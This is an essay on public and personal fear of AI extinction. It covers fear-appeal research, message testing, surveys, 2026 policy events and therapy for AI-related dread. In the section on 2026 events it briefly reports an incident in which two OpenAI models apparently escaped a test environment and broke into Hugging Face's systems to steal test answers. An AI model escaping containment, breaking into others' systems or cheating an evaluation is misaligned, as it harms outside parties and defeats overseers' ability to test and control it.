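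The same evidence is also easy to count twice. Many people who put the risk at 10 percent have already lowered their estimate because so many prophets were wrong, and they shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. Critics also can't treat "it sounds like religion" and "it promises paradise or ruin" as separate evidence, since promising paradise or ruin is a large part of what they mean by sounding like religion.

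For most of the resemblances that critics mention, a ratio nearer to 1.2 than to 3 seems about right.

### Where a belief comes from

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. The article appeared in October 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Ball complains that reporters hardly asked where such claims came from.

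He may be right about where the story came from, but that would not make it false. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. A man who thinks it is raining because he dreamed it has no good reason for his belief, but it may still be raining.

An explanation of this kind can still weaken one reason to worry. If researchers would fear extinction whether or not the danger was real, their fear is not evidence of danger, and anyone who was worried only because Geoffrey Hinton is worried should worry less. But the argument about loss of control doesn't rest on Hinton's authority, and people can check its steps without knowing who thought of them.

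The same test applies to people who are calm. Robert Jay Lifton would attribute their calm to psychic numbing, and others might attribute it to money. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited respected scientists to cast doubt on the hazards of their products. That is a reason to check what such scientists say, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The evidence that cigarettes kill came from the deaths of smokers, not the motives of tobacco companies.

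Incentives can also favour alarm. Quiggin points out that an official who demanded Y2K repairs risked little, while one who advised waiting would have taken the blame for any breakdown. Executives at AI companies have incentives in both directions, since they may profit from making their product sound powerful and from making it sound safe. Anyone who dismisses Coxon's views because of his subculture should be equally ready to dismiss an investor's optimism because of his shares, but it would be better to examine the reasons each gives.

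### What critics can fairly ask for

After so many false alarms, critics can fairly ask for more than a feeling that the end is near. People who warned about Y2K could say what would go wrong and when, and an engineer could test the claim by setting a computer's clock forward. People who warn about superintelligence should likewise say how each step towards catastrophe would happen, and what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right.

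Experts' disagreements are also mostly about mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about extinction risk from the same podcast. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 19 percent were about facts. The guests on one podcast don't represent the whole field, but if they are at all typical, comparing AI researchers with the Millerites doesn't address most of the dispute.

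Dates matter because a probability of extinction is almost impossible to check on its own. Nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival is often weak evidence against it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1 percent. If everyone is still alive in 2037, the first had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the result favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1.

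Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities, which they say make speculation look like measurement. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. Both could be right, because accurate predictions about next year's models would be a reason to listen to a forecaster about extinction, but a fairly weak one.

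Optimists should meet the same standard. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Researchers can test whether such assistants work before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the assistants are as easy to fool as the people who use them, LeCun will have less reason to be calm.

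## Whether fear moves people to act on AI policy

Most people who decide the danger is real do nothing about it. In early summer 2026, more than nine in ten American voters who thought AI would probably cause extinction left it out of their top two political issues. Some campaigners think these voters aren't frightened enough, while others think talk of extinction frightens people into avoiding the subject. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear moves people to act, mostly with messages about things like cigarettes, dangerous driving and dental hygiene.

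### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make when they hear a frightening message. They first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think they can avert the harm, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by not thinking about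 the harm, denying it or resenting the person who warned them.

| How people see the danger | What they do, on Witte's model | An example from Witte | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat | Nothing | Householders who didn't test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer, although the test was cheap | An investor who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction |
| High threat, high efficacy | Control the danger | A sunbather who starts using sunscreen | A voter who writes to Congress because she thinks a law would work |
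| High threat, low efficacy | Control their fear | Someone who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer and avoids the subject | A parent who stops reading about AI because nobody seems able to stop it |

The same person can move from one row to another. Someone who thinks condoms protect fairly well may use them as messages about AIDS grow more alarming, then stop when the disease sounds so terrible that protection seems hopeless. Witte calls this the critical point, beyond which more fear leads to less protection.

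She also connected her model to the map of dread risk and unknown risk. People tend to find dreaded hazards very threatening, and they tend not to know what to do about hazards they don't understand. Nuclear reactor accidents are both dreaded and poorly understood, and superintelligence probably is too. If so, the model predicts that people who hear warnings of extinction will mostly manage their feelings.

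After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe, but a poll near two French nuclear power stations suggests that people wanted other information. Only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

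The model doesn't apply neatly to politics. Sunbathers can protect themselves by putting on sunscreen, but protection from extinction requires collective action. A person's efficacy therefore depends on whether a law would work, whether Congress would pass it, and whether one more letter would make any difference. Some people write letters even though one more almost never does.

Witte also counted angry protests by people living near a reactor, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. That makes sense to an official who wants the neighbours to follow safety advice, but a campaigner who wants the reactor closed would call the same protests a success. So even if the model is right about what frightened people feel, we can't tell from it whether they will be politically active.

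### What the experiments on fear found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and found a small but fairly dependable effect. On average, people who received a more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions and behaviour than the comparison group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the added fear made no difference.

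Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would work, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages that said neither still worked, with an average effect of 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Their results support Witte's theory that efficacy statements make fear appeals more effective, but count against its prediction of avoidance.

Very frightening messages were also no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones, although this comparison used only 21 samples. Fear appeals worked better for things people had to do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they had to keep doing. Fear may therefore do more to get people to sign a petition than to keep them campaigning for years.

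A message can leave out any statement about efficacy without leaving people hopeless, because most people already know, for example, that they can floss their teeth. Few of the 248 samples are likely to have heard about a danger that they had no idea how to avert, so the results don't establish that a hopeless message about AI would work half as well as a hopeful one. Only 13 of the samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 0.45.

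The experiments are also better evidence about frightening messages than about fear. Researchers measured how afraid people were in only 71 of the samples. In the rest, the messages may have worked by making people angry or disgusted, or by telling them something they didn't know.

Some psychologists don't accept even the modest conclusion. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which opponents say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies checked whether people actually got vaccinated, and there the fear appeal made no difference. Research on fear of AI has the same shortage of evidence about what people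 actually do.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics accept that fear of extinction leads people to act but think it directs them to the wrong problems. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for action on actual risks. In these critics' view, attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is taken away from problems such as biased software and lost jobs.

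Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with a few opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

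The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm. In the second, they thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which would suggest that the headlines distracted from those harms, but they also thought such harms were more likely. Neither result from the second experiment was clearly significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and neither appeared in the third and largest experiment. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

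So a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers forget about other problems. But the critics also worry about editors, charities and ministers, who have to choose which problems to prioritize. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study could rate every danger as highly as they liked, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only how people judged the risks.

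Other research confirms that concern is easy to raise. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, and those with an identifiable victim increased it more than those with statistics. This puts warnings of extinction at a disadvantage, because they describe harm to everybody rather than to one identifiable person. Michelle Hutchinson fears for her son, who is an identifiable victim, but people who don't know him won't feel that fear in the same way.

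### Why extinction came last in the Seismic test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who wants the public to demand AI regulation should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth.

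The foundation used best-worst choice, which pollsters also call maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four randomly picked messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw a typical message three or four times, alongside different messages. One simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 100 times and was chosen as most compelling 20 times and least compelling 35 times would score −0.15. The method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people can't say that everything is very important.

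When messages are compared only with each other, one has to come last, however good they all are. Suppose 2 percent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 6 percent after reading about extinction, 8 percent after reading about children and 9 percent after reading about jobs. Extinction would come last even though it tripled the number of signatures. It would also come last if reading about it discouraged people from signing. The Seismic test can't distinguish these cases, because it had no group that read nothing, and it didn't ask anyone to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go further than their data when they call existential risk messages "ineffective".

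An average can also hide a message's effect on the people who matter most to a movement. If a message persuades only one person in ten, but persuades her to give up her weekends, it will do badly in a best-worst test and well as a way of finding activists. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already working on AI safety. They conclude that such people are unusual, which is probably true, but most activists are unusual too.

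Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could also affect a theme's overall result. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the result by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They admit that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. The theory has had trouble with replication, and in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages that used the word "death" were still persuasive on average. A more plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, and most people have had a job or a child.

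Even the winning theme may not get people to act. People in the foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Search data offer a little evidence about what people do unprompted. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. His death evidently interested more people in regulation than the warning about extinction did, although a web search is a very small political act.

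### An evening at Harvard

People willing to listen for an hour may respond differently from people who see one sentence on a screen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

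About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

Although the median rose by 20 points, 61 percent of listeners gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 or 60 to 80 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each as its midpoint. The smallest possible rise in the median was therefore from 50 to 70, and in a group of 89, one person changing her mind can be enough to cause it.

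Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have been easier to impress.

The audience was also very different from the public. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. In a separate question, they estimated the probability of extinction on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates aren't forecasts of what will happen. There was no comparison group or later survey, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give the answer that seemed to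 be expected.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people were afraid or planned to act. Someone could come away with a p(doom) of 70 percent and do nothing about it. People thought more about nuclear war after *The Day After*, but the increase faded within weeks.

### Fear compared with hope

Johanna Roniger came closer to testing whether fear is productive in her master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but the hopeful one put more weight on efforts to prevent this.

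The frightening article increased people's sense that AI is dangerous the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. People who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, but believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. However, the frightening article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful supported the pause less. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or talk to someone about them.

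Roniger is frank about the weaknesses. She wrote the articles herself, with only one for each emotion, and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She could choose which article people read but not how they felt, so those who felt afraid may already have been readier to support regulation. She also measured only opinions and intentions. Even so, the dissertation measured fear, efficacy and policy views in the same people, and the results fit the meta-analysis well, in that fear helps a little and so does a remedy people believe in.

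*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey of attitudes to European Union rules, similarly found that people's support for legal requirements depended largely on whether they thought existing policy went far enough. Interest in AI made them more aware of the rules but didn't lead directly to support. If that is right, a frightened person who assumes the government is already doing enough may see no reason to ask for more.

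### What the events of 2026 show

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for American support in developing tools to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the request to an alarming incident that OpenAI had disclosed, in which two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

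Fear was probably part of the reason people signed. The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many had done so out of "a general sense of uneasiness". But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. There was also a commercial motive. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. No company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, so even an executive who wasn't afraid might want rules that bind them all.

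Signing an open letter is better evidence of hope than of fear. *Why They're Worried* (2023) is based on interviews with people who signed an earlier open letter, the 2023 "Pause Letter". Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but that regulators would. Others doubted that regulators could keep up. Yet everyone interviewed had some hope of improving how people understood AI. Somebody who is terrified and thinks the situation is hopeless has no reason to sign, so open letters leave out the group of most concern in Witte's model.

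The government had acted before the employees wrote to it. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting the most advanced systems. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged it had similar capabilities. The stated reason for these severe measures was what the models could do. The measures came before the public warnings of September, so those warnings can't have caused them.

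Public attention surged in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ten days later, CBS News published a poll and reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Without answers to the same questions from August, it is unclear whether the warnings contributed to that view. Most of the public already had reasons to want a slower pace, including concern about jobs.

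People who are concerned about AI but still see benefits in it would also be likely to want it slowed down. Someone with a vivid conviction that AI was going to kill her children would presumably want it stopped. Some respondents may have chosen slowing down because they thought stopping was impossible, but on its face the poll suggests that the public is more worried than terrified.

In the November midterm elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were the winning themes in the Seismic test. The news outlet Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.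 Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, but the groups' support may not have been why the winning candidates won.

The proposals before Congress focus much more on catastrophe than the campaign did. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and another, still a draft, would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None had become law by 4 December.

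Voters heard mostly about jobs and children, and some legislators then proposed powers that would also apply to a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped for something like this. They compare it to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause, the environment. On their account, politicians act because people are angry about everyday harms, and the laws they pass then cover extinction too. The bills fit that account, but they fit equally well with legislators having been alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, or having noticed that the heads of AI companies were asking for rules.

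Fear among AI researchers therefore helped bring about the letter and the resignation, which in turn helped put extinction in the news. Nobody has shown that public fear changed an election result or produced a bill. Congressional offices may have the best evidence, because they keep records of what constituents write to them about. A jump after 8 September in letters about extinction, but not in letters about electricity bills, would be hard to explain without public fear.

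### Mobilisation, resignation and drastic measures

Fear could make some people campaign, others give up, and others support extreme measures.

The case that fear mobilises people is strongest for those who already have some influence. Researchers who were afraid signed statements, spoke to reporters and left their jobs. Judging by the experiments, the effect on the public is probably small, but a small effect may be enough. If warnings raised the share of American adults who contacted Congress about AI from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, no ordinary poll could detect the change, but about half a million more people would write or phone, and Congress would notice. The nuclear freeze movement also relied on a minority, whose members believed that citizens could influence the government.

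Resignation is harder to measure, because people who have given up look much like people who never cared. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, may be an example. The meta-analysis found no sign that fear appeals backfire, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the messages it covered were about dangers that people could do something about.

The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a threat and implies a remedy, not building superintelligence. Hardly any of the book's readers are building it, so they can't carry out the remedy themselves. In Witte's terms, response efficacy is high, because the remedy would work perfectly, but the reader's self-efficacy is low. Whether such a reader writes to Congress or stops thinking about the subject probably depends on how much she trusts Congress.

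There is some direct evidence that fear increases support for drastic measures. Roniger's frightening article had its largest effect on support for a pause, and in the survey of end-of-world beliefs, people who thought the end was near were more willing to accept measures such as martial law. The public as a whole seems more moderate, if most people want to slow AI rather than stop it.

People who call a measure drastic are also assuming something about the size of the danger. Forbidding a company to train a new model would be mild if the model had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but an expensive mistake if the chance were one in a billion. Nobody can work out which is the case from how frightened people are.

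Fear may still affect which remedy people choose. In Roniger's results, support for regulation depended a good deal on whether people thought it would work, while fear was a major driver of support for a pause. Frightened people may prefer whatever sounds strongest. A six-month pause might give researchers time to make AI safer, or everyone might wait and then carry on as before, which would control the fear without reducing the danger.

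## When dread disrupts a life, and what helps

Most people have little say over AI policy, but they can decide how to use their own money and time. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. He seems to be coping. He told an interviewer that extinction isn't inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it.

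### What therapists report

Therapists say clients are bringing up AI more often. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that these conversations had become a regular part of her workday, according to Coleman. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry raised it too. Another psychotherapist there said in November that workers may be struggling with the arrival of AI in their jobs (Mousicos, *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI*, 2026).

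These reports are anecdotes. Neither therapist gives a count of clients who fear extinction rather than unemployment, and both fears are likely to come up most in Silicon Valley. Therapists also see only people who seek help. Blashki, who sees patients in Australia, wrote in February that an AI apocalypse is not an everyday concern for most people, though the fear surfaces when an AI system's strange behavior makes the news. That may be out of date, since it was written before the September warnings.

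Some people who work in AI say their therapists don't understand what they are afraid of. Ramaiz (2026), in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, writes that these clients tend to spend the first few sessions explaining their job. Ramaiz, a clinician, plans to train therapists for free in two online classes in January 2027 and publish a directory of them. The forum post *knowing too much alone* adds that people working on AI risk may expect ridicule before they have explained anything, because others often dismiss alarming forecasts as "catastrophizing". Therapists use the same word for a habit of assuming the worst, so a client may take it as a dismissal of their whole argument.

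### Decisions people put down to the fear

In an article that 不懂经 (2026) reprinted in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed AI workers who had rearranged their lives. A safety researcher whom Price calls Henry saw about a 50 percent chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had given up dating to concentrate on his work and gave a third of his income to AI safety groups. He planned to spend less than $10,000 on a shelter against engineered germs, made from a plant-growing tent and air filters and stocked with three years of food. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money each year than the year before.

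Hope can lead to the same decisions as fear. One person found it hard to imagine leaving money in an account until age 60 because the world would look so different by then, and someone expecting utopia could say the same. 不懂经 reports hearing of young AI researchers who took up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether it is still worth investing in a pension. The answer depends on the odds. If someone retiring in 30 years sees a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money, the expected value of her savings falls by a tenth, about as much as it would with an extra annual fee of 0.35 percent. If she puts the chance at 50 percent, the equivalent fee is about 2.3 percent a year, which is a much better reason to spend more now.

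Even then, she would need something to live on if she survived. Annapurna (2026) asked on LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and both people who replied argued for saving. One pointed out that someone with an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

Alice Blair left MIT because she feared she might not live to graduate, but she is a single case, and far more students seem to change their plans because of jobs. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American students in which 22 percent had changed their major or concentration over concerns about the job market. Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026) argues that AI is putting people off having children by making them anxious about money. Nobody seems to have measured how many people are delaying children because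 they expect extinction. A survey on this would have to rely on people's own explanations, which can be wrong. For example, a student who is already miserable at university may find it easier to give AI as the reason than loneliness.

### Telling concern from disorder

AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo treats it as a source of stress that can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in people who are already vulnerable. The evidence that it causes illness is weak. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in anxiety symptoms and just under 10 percent for depression. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, and anxious people may find technology more stressful. They also used a general questionnaire about stress from technology, not one about fear of extinction.

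A clinician therefore looks for a condition that does have a diagnosis, using an interview and standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Jo would have the clinician check several things, including the four below, which are listed with examples of how they might apply to dread of superintelligence.

| What the clinician checks | Probably a reasonable concern | Possibly a disorder |
|---|---|---|
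| Proportion | She thinks about extinction after an alarming report, and later about something else | She checks for AI news forty times a day |
| Avoidance | He skips films about killer robots | He stops seeing friends in case somebody mentions AI |
| Loss of function | She sleeps badly for a few nights after a big announcement | She has slept badly for months and can no longer do her job |
| Reality testing | He thinks a future system might escape control, and can say what would change his mind | He is certain that a chatbot has already singled him out to die, whatever anyone shows him |

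Proportion is the hardest of the four checks to judge. Jo wants to know whether the fear is out of proportion to the actual threat, but no clinician knows how large that threat is. The other three checks don't require a forecast. A clinician can also ask what a behaviour achieves, since checking the news for the fortieth time is useless however likely the person thinks catastrophe is. Suicidal thoughts need urgent help, whatever prompted them.

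### Why reassurance fails

A therapist can honestly tell someone who is afraid of flying that the plane will almost certainly land safely. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence will be safe, because there are no past cases to count and the experts disagree. If a therapist offers that reassurance anyway, a client who has read the arguments will notice that it is unfounded. She may then decide that the therapist hasn't understood her, and stop listening to advice that would have helped.

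Relying on an expert's confidence doesn't work much better. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a post by someone who offers therapy, describes a computer scientist called Francesca. She finds the case for existential risk solid, but is confused because some leading researchers take it seriously while others think the people who worry about it are weirdos. Even if one famous scientist reassured her, she would worry again after hearing from another who was alarmed.

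Reassurance often fails even when it is true. People with severe health anxiety may feel better after a clear scan, then start to wonder whether the doctor missed something and ask for another. The relief is brief, so they learn to keep asking. Someone who dreads AI gets a new reason to seek reassurance with every model release. Jo warns that searching for information to calm oneself can increase anxiety in this way, and that clinicians should notice when a patient turns to a chatbot for comfort.

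Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* quotes psychologists who suggest remembering that people have feared new technologies before. This may well comfort an illustrator who is worried about work. Applied to fear of extinction, it has the same problems as other arguments from past false alarms. It is more defensible for a therapist to admit that nobody knows what will happen and help the client live with that uncertainty.

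### What therapists can offer

Jo found few studies of treatments for any kind of AI anxiety, and nobody seems to have run a trial of one for dread of extinction, so therapists have to borrow from treatments for other fears.

Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people identify the thoughts that keep them anxious, compare those thoughts with the evidence and gradually face what they avoid. Many trials support it for anxiety disorders. It usually assumes that the patient is overestimating the danger. Jo's examples are about work. In one, a patient who believes AI will completely replace her job comes to think that it may take over some tasks while her judgement still matters. The thought "AI may kill my son" is harder to revise in this way. Jo also suggests using AI for small tasks to learn that it is less threatening than expected. That could help someone who is frightened of chatbots, but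 Michelle Hutchinson fears something that doesn't exist yet, and summarising a document with AI would give her no evidence about it.

The therapy can still correct beliefs that go beyond the argument, for instance that extinction is certain, or that a good mother would never stop thinking about it. The Canadian psychologist Michel Dugas and his colleagues designed a version for generalised anxiety disorder that targets intolerance of uncertainty, so it hardly depends on the odds of catastrophe. Patients practise leaving small things unchecked, and they write out their worst fear and reread it until it frightens them somewhat less. This seems a good fit for dread of superintelligence, though Dugas tested it on people with ordinary chronic worry.

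Acceptance and commitment therapy does not require deciding whether the threat is real. Patients learn to notice a thought as a thought ("I am having the thought that AI will kill us all") and to let the feeling be there without fighting it. Then they ask what they care about and do some of it that day, while still anxious. A-Tjak and colleagues (2015) combined 39 randomised trials on mental and physical health problems and found that the therapy did better than usual care and about as well as established treatments. Patients can accept their fear and still act against the danger. For example, a patient who values protecting others could decide to spend more time campaigning.

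Some people lose their sense of purpose more than they become anxious. The post about Francesca also describes Alex, an engineer at a company working against ageing. He believes AI will either destroy humanity or bring a utopia that ends ageing anyway, so he quits, and he wonders whether he should invest, exercise or even floss. Existential therapists would recognise this as a sharper form of an old problem, since everyone eventually dies and most people still look after themselves.

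William Breitbart developed meaning-centred psychotherapy for people with advanced cancer, so it doesn't assume that the threat is exaggerated. In a 2015 trial with 253 patients, it reduced depression and hopelessness more than a support group did, but was no better at reducing anxiety. It might therefore suit Alex better than it would suit someone who lies awake worrying. It also encourages patients to think about their legacy, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit it. A therapist would have to put more weight on things worth doing even if nothing comes after them, such as spending an afternoon with one's child.

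Jo and Blashki both recommend limiting news to a few trusted sources. People can follow this advice whatever they think of the danger, because it assumes only that the extra headlines add fear without adding useful knowledge. The evidence comes from other events. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 Americans and found that people who had followed six or more hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Stressed people may also watch more news, so this doesn't prove that the coverage caused the stress. Limiting news is also hard for a researcher whose job is to follow AI.

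Blashki also tells worried people to ask for guardrails and support regulation. Collective action makes sense only if the threat is real enough to act on and the action might work. Scientific American reports that Kat Lyons, an animation artist, felt more secure and hopeful after getting involved in a union, but Lyons's fear was about losing work.

### Joanna Macy's despair work

The American Buddhist scholar and antinuclear activist Joanna Macy thought that people should face their despair about the world together before trying to act. In *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983), she described such pain as a healthy response to real danger, which does harm only when people deny it. Her group workshops went roughly like this:

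1. People say what they fear for the world, often in pairs. One finishes a sentence that the leader has begun, and the other listens without arguing or comforting.
2. They let themselves feel grief, anger or fear in front of the group.
3. They discover that others feel the same, and come to see the pain as a sign of their connection to other people.
4. They plan something to do.

Macy's approach is close to the opposite of reassurance, and it would probably appeal to people whose friends think they are catastrophizing. But Macy, like Robert Jay Lifton, assumed that suppressed feeling stopped people from acting, and the evidence for that was thin. Nobody seems to have compared her workshops with another kind of group in a randomised trial. People chose to attend, and having company may have produced much of the benefit. A room full of frightened people could also raise one another's p(doom)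 without anyone offering a new argument.

### Climate anxiety, action and paralysis

Hsiung's *The AI Pandemic* quotes a conference announcement's claim that global anxiety has moved from nuclear war to climate change and now to AI. Climate anxiety is the most useful recent comparison because psychologists have studied it in many countries and because, as with AI, a therapist can't honestly tell clients there is nothing to fear.

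Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021). Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six percent agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39 percent were hesitant to have children. More distressed people also tended to feel more betrayed by their governments. The respondents came from online panels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and people who are hesitant at 19 may still have children later. Still, the survey covered feelings and their effects on daily life, which pollsters have hardly asked about for extinction by AI.

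Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied climate anxiety in 12,246 people across 32 countries. More anxious people had lower wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They did more for the environment in their own lives in 24 countries, but were more involved in activism in only 12. These are correlations, so anxiety may lead people to activism, but activism may also make people anxious. The findings count against the idea that anxiety usually paralyses people, but they also suggest that it more often leads to changes in people's own lives than to activism.

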